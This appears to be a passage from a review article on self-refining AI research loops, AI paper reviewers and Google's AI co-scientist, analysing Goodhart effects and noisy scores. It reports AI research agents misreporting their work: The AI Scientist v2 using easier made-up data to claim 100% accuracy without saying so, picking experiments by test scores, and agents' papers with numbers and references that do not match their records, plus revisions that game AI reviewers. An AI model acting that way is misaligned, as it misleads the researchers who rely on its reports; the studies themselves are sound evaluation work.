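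Scientists preferred generated hypotheses that resembled their own. When the cosine similarity between a generated hypothesis and a scientist's own was 0.1 higher, the scientist rated it about 0.3 points higher for probability and 0.2 points higher for feasibility, but 0.3 points lower for novelty. Some of this preference may be sound judgement, because the scientists had already gathered evidence about their own hypotheses. But they were also more willing to adopt a similar idea than a dissimilar one with the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

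An idea's probability counted more than twice as much as its novelty in these scientists' willingness to adopt it. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study instead gave high overall scores to ideas they found novel and exciting. The fields and the questions differed, but experts' preferences are evidently not a single target, and a loop that pleased one of these groups might disappoint the other.

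Bao and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the idea that a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs, and the one rated as more probable in 67%, while existing judges were mostly near chance. The model is a better proxy for scientists' opinions, but a loop that optimised its probability score could still game it by moving ideas closer to what scientists already believe.

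### Whether repeated critique narrows a pool of ideas

If a critic asks for the same kind of improvement every time, different ideas might become more alike as a model revises them. There is little direct evidence on this, and it conflicts.

Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, found that ideas became more similar after a single round of revision. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote ideas on ten topics, revised them and scored the results. Revising all the candidates raised the average score from 3.9 to 6.4 but also raised the share of near-duplicates from 2% to 24%. Revising only a varied subset limited that share to 17%.

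By contrast, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, found that self-critique increased the share of distinct ideas when GPT-4o-mini wrote on the seven topics from Si and colleagues' study. The share was 69% without critique, 77% after one round, 80% after two, 85% after three and 86% after four. The extra rounds did little for quality as judged by GPT-4. When it ranked proposals from the longer loops against proposals revised once, each group took about half of the top places.

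The two studies may disagree partly because their unrevised ideas differed in variety. Almost all of Zhang's were distinct, so revision could hardly have made them more varied, while nearly a third of those in the other study were duplicates. Zhang's scoring also rewarded proposals that named a dataset, a baseline and a metric, and adding the same kinds of detail can make texts look alike. Neither study included human ratings, so we do not know whether experts would have found the revised ideas more or less varied.

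Both studies also counted duplicates with embeddings, which can miss differences that matter in a hypothesis. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took biological hypotheses written as chains of causes and replaced only the first cause. An embedding measure classified 8% of the altered hypotheses as different from the originals, while a language model classified 83% as different with written criteria and 38% without them. Si and colleagues used a different embedding model on a different kind of text, but their pools may likewise have contained more than 200 distinct ideas.

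Byun and colleagues also ran critiques on four unpublished research problems, starting each time from the same hypotheses. Without critique, repeated runs ended with the same mechanisms. With one round of critique, 58% to 76% of matched pairs of runs ended with different mechanisms. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 percentage points of change beyond this random variation.

Most of the change in direction therefore came from the first critique, and the new direction depended heavily on chance. This is some evidence against a critic pulling every draft towards the same answer. However, Byun and colleagues compared matching hypotheses from different runs, so they could have missed a critic that changed each hypothesis but narrowed the pool as a whole. They also had no experimental results to show whether the new mechanisms were better.

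Discussions between several agents give only indirect evidence. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that ideas became more varied over the rounds of a single discussion, even though separate discussions could produce similar proposals. The effective number of different proposals was 8.1 when the agents played junior researchers working as equals, but 4.7 when they played experts from different fields. Variety therefore depended on how the agents interacted as well as on the number of rounds. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), diversity peaked in the second round of a search by several agents and then fell slightly, while the share of highly rated ideas kept rising.

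### Experts who change their scores

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six generated ideas and one human idea on a scale from 0 to 10. A median of 23 days later, the researchers rated another set that included the same human idea, without being told beforehand that it would return. The reliability of their scores for this idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points for us to be confident that the change wasn't just noise.

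The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and the weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change measurably. The study is therefore better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that the group's standards drifted.

Zhang, Wang and Chen fitted a model judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the generated ideas for the second. The generated ideas' average score rose by 0.29 points between the two sets, but the unchanged human idea's score rose by more. Subtracting each person's change on the human idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

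That interval is wide enough to include a real improvement. On average, nearly half of the generated ideas were the same in both sets, which limited the difference the new judge could make. When the researchers counted only the ideas that differed, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, still indistinguishable from zero. Each person had only one repeated idea, so the correction was noisy. Repeating several ideas would make it more precise but lengthen a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

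## Papers revised to satisfy an AI reviewer

A self-refinement loop can change more in a finished paper than in an idea. The generator can reword the paper, reorganise it or, if it has the code, run missing experiments. Some of these changes can raise a reviewer's score without improving the science. In two studies from 2026, models repeatedly revised whole papers in response to an AI reviewer. In one, the model could change only the text, while in the other it could also run new experiments.

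### Rewording 984 submissions

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service for the main conferences on language processing. Conferences had rejected about a third of the papers. Human reviewers had given each paper an overall score from 1 to 5, in half-point steps.

Before revising any papers, Hatzel and colleagues compared human scores with those of six models, each using five different prompts. People who reviewed the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.264. The models' average correlations with human scores were similar, ranging from 0.173 to 0.281, but these figures are inflated because the researchers compared each model's score with the closest human score. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, only slightly better than the 0.68 points from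 giving every paper 2.5.

Scores also varied when the same model reviewed the same paper more than once. Four of the models reviewed each paper three times with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, the three scores were not all the same, and for 22.1% they differed by more than half a point.

In the revision loop, Qwen3.6-35B was both reviewer and editor. In each of ten rounds, it reviewed the current version and proposed edits in response. The strictest setting allowed only cosmetic changes. As a control, Hatzel and colleagues had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly. These are the shares of papers whose scores had changed by the end:

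| Treatment | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing, repeated reviews only | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic editing, all papers | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Cosmetic editing, rejected papers | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Cosmetic editing, accepted papers | 33% | 43% | 24% |

Scores rose for 36% of the cosmetically edited papers, but also for 27% of the unedited ones. Cosmetic editing therefore increased the share of papers whose scores rose by about 9 percentage points, and reduced the share whose scores fell by about 6. The average gain was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, but reached 0.32 for rejected papers. Scores rose less reliably in a setting that permitted fabrication than with cosmetic editing.

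Even this small gain may not be reward hacking, because clearer writing is a real improvement that human reviewers might also have rewarded. Hatzel and colleagues did not ask people to review the edited papers, so their experiment cannot settle the question.

### Revisions checked by people

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did include a human check. It simulated a conference in which DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers and DeepSeek-V3 revised those that scored below 6 out of 10. One revision raised the average score from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers.

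Annotators then checked the issues the reviewer had raised about the 22 model-written papers. They set aside 56 issues that no change to the text could fix, and found an improvement in 81 of the other 174 (47%). The higher scores therefore reflected some real progress. But the annotators compared only the paragraphs relevant to each issue, so they could have missed damage elsewhere. The model had also predicted the results in these papers instead of running the experiments, so a revision could explain a result better without making it more likely to be true.

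In another test, Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase was about two thirds of the gain from a full revision, although the two tests used different sets of papers.

The simulated conference also accepted a paper as soon as one version passed, and all 22 of the model-written papers passed within two revisions. Under this kind of rule, a paper can be accepted because of random variation in its scores. For example, an unchanged paper with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts.

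### Revising with new experiments

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave the generator much more freedom. It worked on 30 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had rejected 25 of them and narrowly accepted 5. All had public code that could run on a single GPU. The generator could search the literature, change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper, but it had to keep each paper's central contribution. Five revisions of one paper took about nine hours and cost about $65.

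The AI reviewer searched an index of about a million papers, then wrote a review and gave a score. It was given only the current manuscript, without earlier drafts, reviews or scores. This should prevent the anchoring that may have inflated GPT-3.5's essay scores. But the generator kept every earlier review and saw the score of its previous draft, so it could still learn what the reviewer scored highly. A reviewer without memory also cannot detect when a revision drops an inconvenient result.

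Vats and colleagues compared three sources of guidance. They also scored the drafts from one condition with Stanford Reviewer, a public reviewing tool whose comments never reached the generator. The gains in this table compare each original paper with its best revision:

| Condition | Guidance for first revision | Guidance for next four | Gain, own reviewer | Gain, Stanford Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
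| Human reviews first | Conference reviews | New AI review each round | 1.16 points | 0.65 points |
| AI reviews throughout | AI review | New AI review each round | Nearly the same final score as above | Not scored |
| Self-revision | Fixed prompt asking for self-criticism | Same prompt | Much smaller | Not scored |

In the first condition, the average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 5.37 to 6.53 out of 10. Only 12 of the 30 original papers scored at least 6, but all 30 did at their best revision.

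Taking each paper's highest-scoring revision inflates these gains, for the same reason that best-of-n selection does. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly chosen papers. The originals average 5.3, the fifth revisions 5.8 and the highest-scoring revisions 6.6. More than half of the 1.3-point gain in this sample therefore comes from choosing a draft after seeing its score.

Noise in the reviews could account for much of that gain. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the reviewer's scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of one point, choosing the best of five would therefore gain an average of 1.16 points without any revision. Reviewing unedited papers repeatedly, as *Review Arcade* did, would have measured this noise. Noise does not easily explain why self-revision gained much less, because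 the same reviewer scored those drafts.

### Weaknesses in execution and in the idea

The generator resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing comparisons, thin evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea (11%), such as a lack of novelty or significance.

The instructions made that second result likely, because they required the generator to record as unresolved any objection it could answer only by replacing the central contribution. The experiment therefore shows that better experiments rarely make up for a weak idea. It leaves open whether a model could improve the idea itself.

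The result counts in the reviewer's favour, because a judge that simply rewarded longer or more polished papers might have dropped its objections to the idea as the drafts improved. Vats and colleagues checked the novelty objections that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen of the 17 objections to ideas named specific earlier work. All 23 papers they cited existed, and the researchers judged that each supported the objection.

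To estimate how many rejected papers this kind of revision might help, researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. It attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. More experiments might therefore address the stated reasons for about half of the rejections.

A reviewer's score can also be more generous than its written comments. One revised paper, about attacks on image models, reported a detector that perfectly separated manipulated inputs from clean ones. The reviewer pointed out that the test used only 15 images, too few to support the claim, but still gave the paper 6 out of 10 and recommended acceptance.

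### Agreement between two AI reviewers

Vats and colleagues conclude from Stanford Reviewer's higher scores that the papers improved and that the generator had not merely optimised for one reviewer. Stanford Reviewer never guided a revision, so its higher scores make it less likely that the generator only exploited quirks peculiar to the first reviewer.

A second AI reviewer cannot rule out errors that it shares with the first, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Both reviewers also read only the manuscript, so if a new table contained a wrong number, neither could check it against the code's output.

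The researchers also did not score the self-revised drafts with Stanford Reviewer, which would have been the most informative comparison. They used it only for the condition that began with human reviews. A reviewer's comments reveal what raises its scores, so guided drafts should score higher with the same reviewer even if its comments are partly a matter of taste. Scores from a different reviewer would have shown how much of the advantage remained.

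The importance of a 0.65-point gain depends on how well Stanford Reviewer separates good papers from bad ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to score 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a difference of only 0.25. Human scores for the two groups differed by 1.52, partly because the conference used those scores to decide what to accept. Vats and colleagues found a stronger relationship on their own set of ICLR papers, where Stanford Reviewer's scores correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings.

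The best revisions in *AppliedScientist* scored 6.15 with Stanford Reviewer, well above its average for accepted papers. This is weak evidence that a few hours of extra experiments made mostly rejected papers better than typical accepted ones, because Stanford Reviewer barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones. To find out whether they did, human reviewers would have to compare the original and revised papers without knowing which was which.

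### Faults that are invisible in the manuscript

AI reviewers have judged machine-written papers from the manuscript alone since the first systems that automated the whole research process. Sakana AI and collaborators presented one such system, The AI Scientist, in 2024. It generated machine learning research ideas, adapted code templates, ran experiments and wrote papers. An automated reviewer then scored each manuscript, and the system stored the results for use in later rounds, so a mistake by the reviewer could influence which ideas came next.

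Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated the system independently in 2025, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The system also described established techniques as new. It is now old, so these results are weak evidence of how often current systems fail, but a plausible wrong number looks the same in a manuscript whichever system wrote it.

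Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such hidden faults in two later systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two classes. In one experiment they gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

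The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. In those runs, it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, rather than training on the test data. The finished papers sometimes failed to mention this, so someone who read only the paper would see an excellent result.

Another experiment examined how the systems chose which result to pursue or report. Researchers should use held-out test data only to check a method they have already chosen. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed the order of only the test results, so the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

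Regressional Goodhart can occur in the experiment itself. If a system reports the best of 20 attempts, the reported score can be inflated even if every number in the paper is correct, and a reviewer would need to know about the other 19 attempts to notice.

The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy datasets more often when it was given the best previous score on each one. The researchers offered it 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. With the scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% without them. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

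### Auditing the code and logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these faults. For each of four faults (unsuitable datasets, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting), they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, and again with the code and experiment logs.

In the 2025 preprint, its accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the code and logs. Liu and colleagues report 53.7% and 81.5% for the version published in 2026. In the preprint, accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%. The researchers had inserted many of the faults themselves, including the leaks, and naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

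The extra information did not make the auditor reliable enough to decide alone. In the preprint, it still raised a false alarm about 30% of the sound projects while catching 78% of the faulty ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct:

0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.22

A person could still use such an auditor to decide where to look. An alarm that identifies a line of code is quicker to check than a low score for "quality".

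### Reviews of 117 papers with and without the records

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with papers written entirely by newer agents. Their system, ResearchArena, gave Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code brief guidelines and a computer science topic. The agents chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper, and could critique and revise their work at each stage. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 39 papers.

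Stanford Reviewer scored the manuscripts. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, the researchers inspected the papers and records themselves. The last two columns show what they found:

| Author | Score from text alone | Score with records | Paper did not match records | False or incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
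| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When scored on their text alone, Claude Code's papers rated slightly higher than the average ICLR 2025 submission and half a point higher than Codex's. When the scoring also took the records into account, Claude Code's lead shrank to 0.09 points. Mismatches between the papers and the records included numbers that differed from the saved results and methods that were not in the code.

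The reviewers changed as well as their access to the records, so the lower scores are not due to the records alone. The agents had different instructions from Stanford Reviewer, including a rule to reject any paper whose numbers did not match its results. Zhang and colleagues did not have the same agents review the text alone. The size of the drop is also only loosely related to the faults in the papers. Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores fell by almost the same amount, although Kimi Code's papers had mismatches more than twice as often.

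The manual inspection is stronger evidence, because anyone can compare a number in a paper with a results file. It also found that 41% of Codex's papers had too little evidence, for example from one small dataset or a single run, even though Codex rarely misreported its results. Both kinds of AI review gave credit for honestly reported negative results, but the researchers did not count these as a strength in themselves. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

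These checks require records that developers often do not release. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reader who has only the code can find out that a program trained on its test data, but not how many other experiments the system ran before choosing the one in the paper.

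## Google's AI co-scientist and its laboratory tests

The agents in those audits could run their own experiments because the work was all software. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses mainly in biomedicine, where people have to do the experiments. It writes hypotheses, then ranks and revises them based on its own evaluations. Several laboratories have tested the results in living cells or compared them with unpublished findings.

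Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. They built it on Gemini 2.0, then Google's newest family of language models. *Nature* published a later version of the work on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026).

### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, with any preferences or limits on the experiments. Several agents, which are Gemini models with different instructions, then work on it in turn:

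- Generation. This agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, some of them by simulating a debate between scientists.
- Reflection. This is the critic. It reviews each hypothesis with the help of web searches, works through the proposed mechanism step by step, and splits the hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately.
- Ranking. This is the judge. It compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate of several turns for the leading ones and a single comparison for the rest.
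- Evolution. This agent simplifies, combines or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions enter the tournament as extra competitors, and the old ones stay in it.
- Meta-review. This agent summarises the recurring criticisms and the patterns in wins and losses. The other agents receive the summary in their prompts for the next round.

Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses are. The scientist can add ideas or reviews at any stage and receives an overview of the top-ranked proposals at the end.

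Keeping the old versions means that a bad revision cannot simply replace a good hypothesis. It has to beat it first.

The meta-review increases the optimisation pressure by giving the generator a summary of what the judge tends to reward. Selection alone would give the generator no information about why a hypothesis won. With the summary, the system also revises hypotheses to suit the judge.

In the debates, the model is instructed to judge which hypothesis is more likely to be correct, more useful, more detailed, more novel and more desirable to carry out, and it gives a single verdict covering all of these. In the invented example about sleep and colds, the third version of the hypothesis could win a debate because it was novel and detailed, even though it was the least likely to be true.

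### How a win changes an Elo rating

The ranking agent turns its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between A and B, their ratings give A an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

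Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against a leader rated 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and moves to 1224.3, while the leader drops to 1375.7. If it loses, its rating falls by only 7.7 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

This calculation doesn't take into account whether either hypothesis is true. If later hypotheses have higher ratings, the same judge has been preferring them to earlier ones. That would happen if they were more likely to be true, but also if they were only more detailed or more persuasive to Gemini.

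The top rating can rise even when the judge's verdicts are random. Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average stays at 1200, but luck spreads the ratings out. With K at 32 and opponents paired at random, random verdicts would eventually produce ratings with a standard deviation of about 54 points. The highest of 10 hypotheses would then average about 1283, and the highest of 100 about 1335. A chart of the best rating over time would look like progress, but this is regressional Goodhart again.

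The co-scientist's verdicts are not random, but they may have consistent biases, which more matches cannot remove. Sternlicht and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts on novelty can also change with the wording of the prompt. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) lists the AI co-scientist among research systems that do not use a critic from a different developer. The paper proposes having another company's model review each step, but presents this as a precaution. In its small trial, with 43 planted defects, models from two companies interpreted the same rulebook differently, and the results did not show that either was better.

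### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

Gottweis and colleagues first checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The system produced and ranked several answers to each of the 198 questions in the hardest subset. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

The ratings of correct and wrong answers can overlap a lot even when there is a trend on average. The supplement to the 2026 version also reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and the ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones only weakly. Comparing the accuracy of the top-rated answer with that of a random answer from the same pool would show what the ranking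 added.

GPQA is also a favourable test because its answers follow from established science, so a judge with knowledge of the subject can recognise a mistake. But a new hypothesis about a disease may be false without contradicting any of that knowledge.

The other automated evidence is circular. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computation, but a tournament should produce this rise even if the hypotheses do not improve. On 15 difficult goals chosen by experts, the co-scientist's proposals received higher ratings than those of other leading models, but only the co-scientist had revised its proposals to win this kind of comparison.

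Experts then rated proposals for 11 of those 15 goals. They preferred the co-scientist's proposals overall and gave them the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). The co-scientist's average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best, so other models often beat it. Eleven goals are too few to detect any but a large difference. More importantly, the experts compared different systems. To check the tournament, they would have had to compare the co-scientist's high-ranked hypotheses with its low-ranked ones, without knowing which were which.

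### Drugs for leukaemia

The goal of the first laboratory test was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. The request was for drugs that stop leukaemia cells from multiplying, "particularly MOLM13", a line of cells that laboratories grow from one patient's cancer. Scientists reviewed the system's proposals and chose which to test.

Some of the proposed drugs, including binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence supporting their use against the disease. Gottweis and colleagues described others, such as KIRA6 and leflunomide, as completely new candidates. Several of the drugs they tested, though not all, inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations realistic in patients. They also tested combinations and found some drugs that worked better together.

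KIRA6 inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. The system had predicted that the compound would work best in MOLM-13, but it worked better in another line. The request had singled out MOLM-13, which may have influenced the prediction. Ranking by debate could not have exposed the mistake unless the judge already knew how each line would respond.

These experiments compared cells at different doses of the same drug. This is the right way to find out whether a drug inhibits the cells, but it barely tests the ranking, because nobody knows how many lower-ranked drugs would also have inhibited them. Many drugs harm cultured cells at a high enough dose. And where a drug already had preclinical evidence, the system could have rated it highly by recalling the literature.

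A positive result supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis behind it. A drug that kills leukaemia cells may work through a different mechanism from the one proposed, and it may still fail in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the co-scientist as an example of the risk that people will mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

### Drugs for liver fibrosis

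The second test compared the co-scientist's drug candidates with a human expert's. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, studies liver fibrosis, which is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind (2026), he asked the co-scientist for three drug candidates and picked two more himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. His laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of the co-scientist's candidates reduced fibrosis, but neither of Peltz's did.

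Five drugs are too few to show that the co-scientist chose better. If two of the five work, the co-scientist's three would include both with probability 3/10 even if they were a random selection from the five. Choosing drugs because they are prominent in the literature is also only one strategy an expert might use.

The full study, reported in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), tested 25 drugs on organoids, small clusters of several types of human liver cell. Five drugs significantly reduced fibrosis. Three were already known to do so, which shows that the test could detect a working drug. The other two were the co-scientist's suggestions, and both act on proteins that control which genes a cell uses.

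The novelty of those two suggestions is disputed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that researchers already knew the drugs were antifibrotic. If so, the co-scientist still did useful work by finding good candidates in a large literature, but the judge overrated their novelty.

### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

In the third test, the experiment came before the hypothesis. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that live in the chromosomes of bacteria. A cf-PICI can build a protein shell around a copy of itself, but the shell needs a tail to enter another cell. It takes this tail from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. A tail usually works on only certain bacteria, so the presence of the same cf-PICIs in many species was puzzling.

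He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle in the laboratory by finding that the shells can attach to tails from phages that infect different species, which lets the DNA cross from one species to another. Before that paper came out, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) put the question to the co-scientist, as they report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Within two days it proposed that cf-PICIs interact with various phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

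The unpublished result was a held-out check, and it is better evidence than the experts' ratings because it compared the system's answer with what the bacteria do. No one had to choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory, either. Penadés told the BBC that the system returned five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. If all five were plausible, a random order would have put the correct one first one time in five.

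However, part of the answer was already public. In 2023, Penadés's group had published a paper whose title says that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together. Critics therefore objected to headlines claiming that the system had solved in two days what took scientists ten years. During that decade, the scientists had also discovered some of those pieces and had to show that the explanation was true.

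The choice of question also gave the system some help. The people who chose it already knew the answer, so they knew that the question had one and that the spread between species was the right thing to ask about. A scientist starting a new project can't be sure of either. A single question is also not enough to estimate a success rate. For that, researchers would need to test the system on many unpublished results from different laboratories, including some that contradicted the obvious reading of earlier papers.

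### An experiment on the ranking

Peltz, Penadés and Costa are co-authors of *Towards an AI co-scientist*, as is Vikram Dhillon of Houston Methodist hospital. Their experiments on cells and bacteria provided external checks on the hypotheses, but the experiments were not independent of the project. An outside laboratory might choose different questions or report more of the failed proposals.

Together the three tests show that the co-scientist can put workable ideas near the top of its list. They are much weaker evidence about whether the tournament put them there. A success could come from the knowledge Gemini drew on for the first drafts, from the literature search, from the ranking, or from the scientists who chose among the finalists. Success also depends on how easy the test is to pass. If 40% of the drugs in a pool would inhibit a certain cell line, five drugs picked at random would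 include at least three successes 32% of the time.

To test the ranking, a laboratory could take hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of the final list and run the same experiment on all of them. The experimenters should not know the ranks and should define success in advance. Existing drugs and cultured leukaemia cells would suit this test well, because adding one more drug costs little. If the ranking works, the success rate should fall from the top of the list to the bottom.

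The number of drugs needed depends on how much the success rates of the top and bottom groups differ. If 60% of the top group and 20% of the bottom group succeeded, about 23 drugs in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 30% and 10%, each group would need about 62. Even the smaller experiment, with 46 drugs in total, would be nearly twice the size of the liver study.

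Drugs with earlier evidence against the disease should form a separate group. Otherwise the ranking could succeed just by placing known drugs above unknown ones, which a literature search could do without a tournament. The laboratory could also test some first drafts of hypotheses alongside the evolution agent's revisions of them. If the revised versions received higher ratings from the judge but succeeded no more often in the laboratory, the revisions would not have improved the hypotheses.

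## Research loops scored by experiments and machine-checked proofs

The AI co-scientist ranked its hypotheses before anyone tested them in a laboratory. In machine learning, experiments can be cheap enough for a loop to run one on every idea and keep the ideas that work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, using a program to carry out the ideas. The Stanford group's earlier study had needed 43 researchers to carry out 43 ideas.

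### From an idea to a result

The generator writes an idea in ordinary language. A program called the implementer passes the idea and the existing code to a language model, which writes ten alternative sets of changes. If a set does not fit the code, the model receives the error log and tries up to two more times. The implementer keeps the first set that fits. A scheduler then finds free processors, and a worker runs the changed code and stores the results.

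Si and colleagues set up two tasks. In the first, the generator had to reduce the time needed to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28. A lower loss means better predictions of text the model has not seen. The loop trained every version for 25 minutes and scored it by 1/loss. The researchers measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the winner. In the second task, the generator had to improve the method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The score was the highest accuracy on a validation set at any point in training.

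The search ran for ten rounds. The first round contained only new ideas. In later rounds, the generator wrote some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting code, and others that were meant to be completely different. The share of combinations started at half and grew. These were the best results:

| Task | Starting code | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
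| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Minutes to train the language model | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human results came from a Stanford class assignment for the mathematics task and a public leaderboard for the training task. The human result on the training task was more than nine times as fast as the search's. Reliable scores showed which of the loop's ideas worked but did not supply better ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best mathematics method in round two by removing parts of the standard method and tuning the settings. Its results then levelled off, as did GPT-5's, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds.

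When GPT-5 wrote up to 240 ideas for the training task independently of one another, the best of them did clearly worse than the best idea from a search of the same size. The search therefore used feedback from earlier results to improve later ideas, not just to pick the best one, at least for this model and task.

### Training on experimental results

Si and colleagues also used the results to train a generator, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning. An idea scored 0 if its code failed to run. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average score on the other task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

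Both averages were still below the score of the unchanged starting code, which was 48.0% on the first task and about 0.307 on the second. Failed runs counted as zero, which probably explains much of the gap. If every idea that ran on the second task had only matched the starting code, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have produced the same rise in the average.

During training, the generator moved towards ideas that were easy to run. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and its reasoning became shorter. On the second task, two simple changes (swapping one standard component for another, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training) made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

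The experiments' results improved on average, so this is not reward hacking in the usual sense. But the loop optimised the average when its users wanted the maximum, and a researcher who wants one breakthrough gains little from 119 versions of two safe ideas. Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, and saw no clear gain from any.

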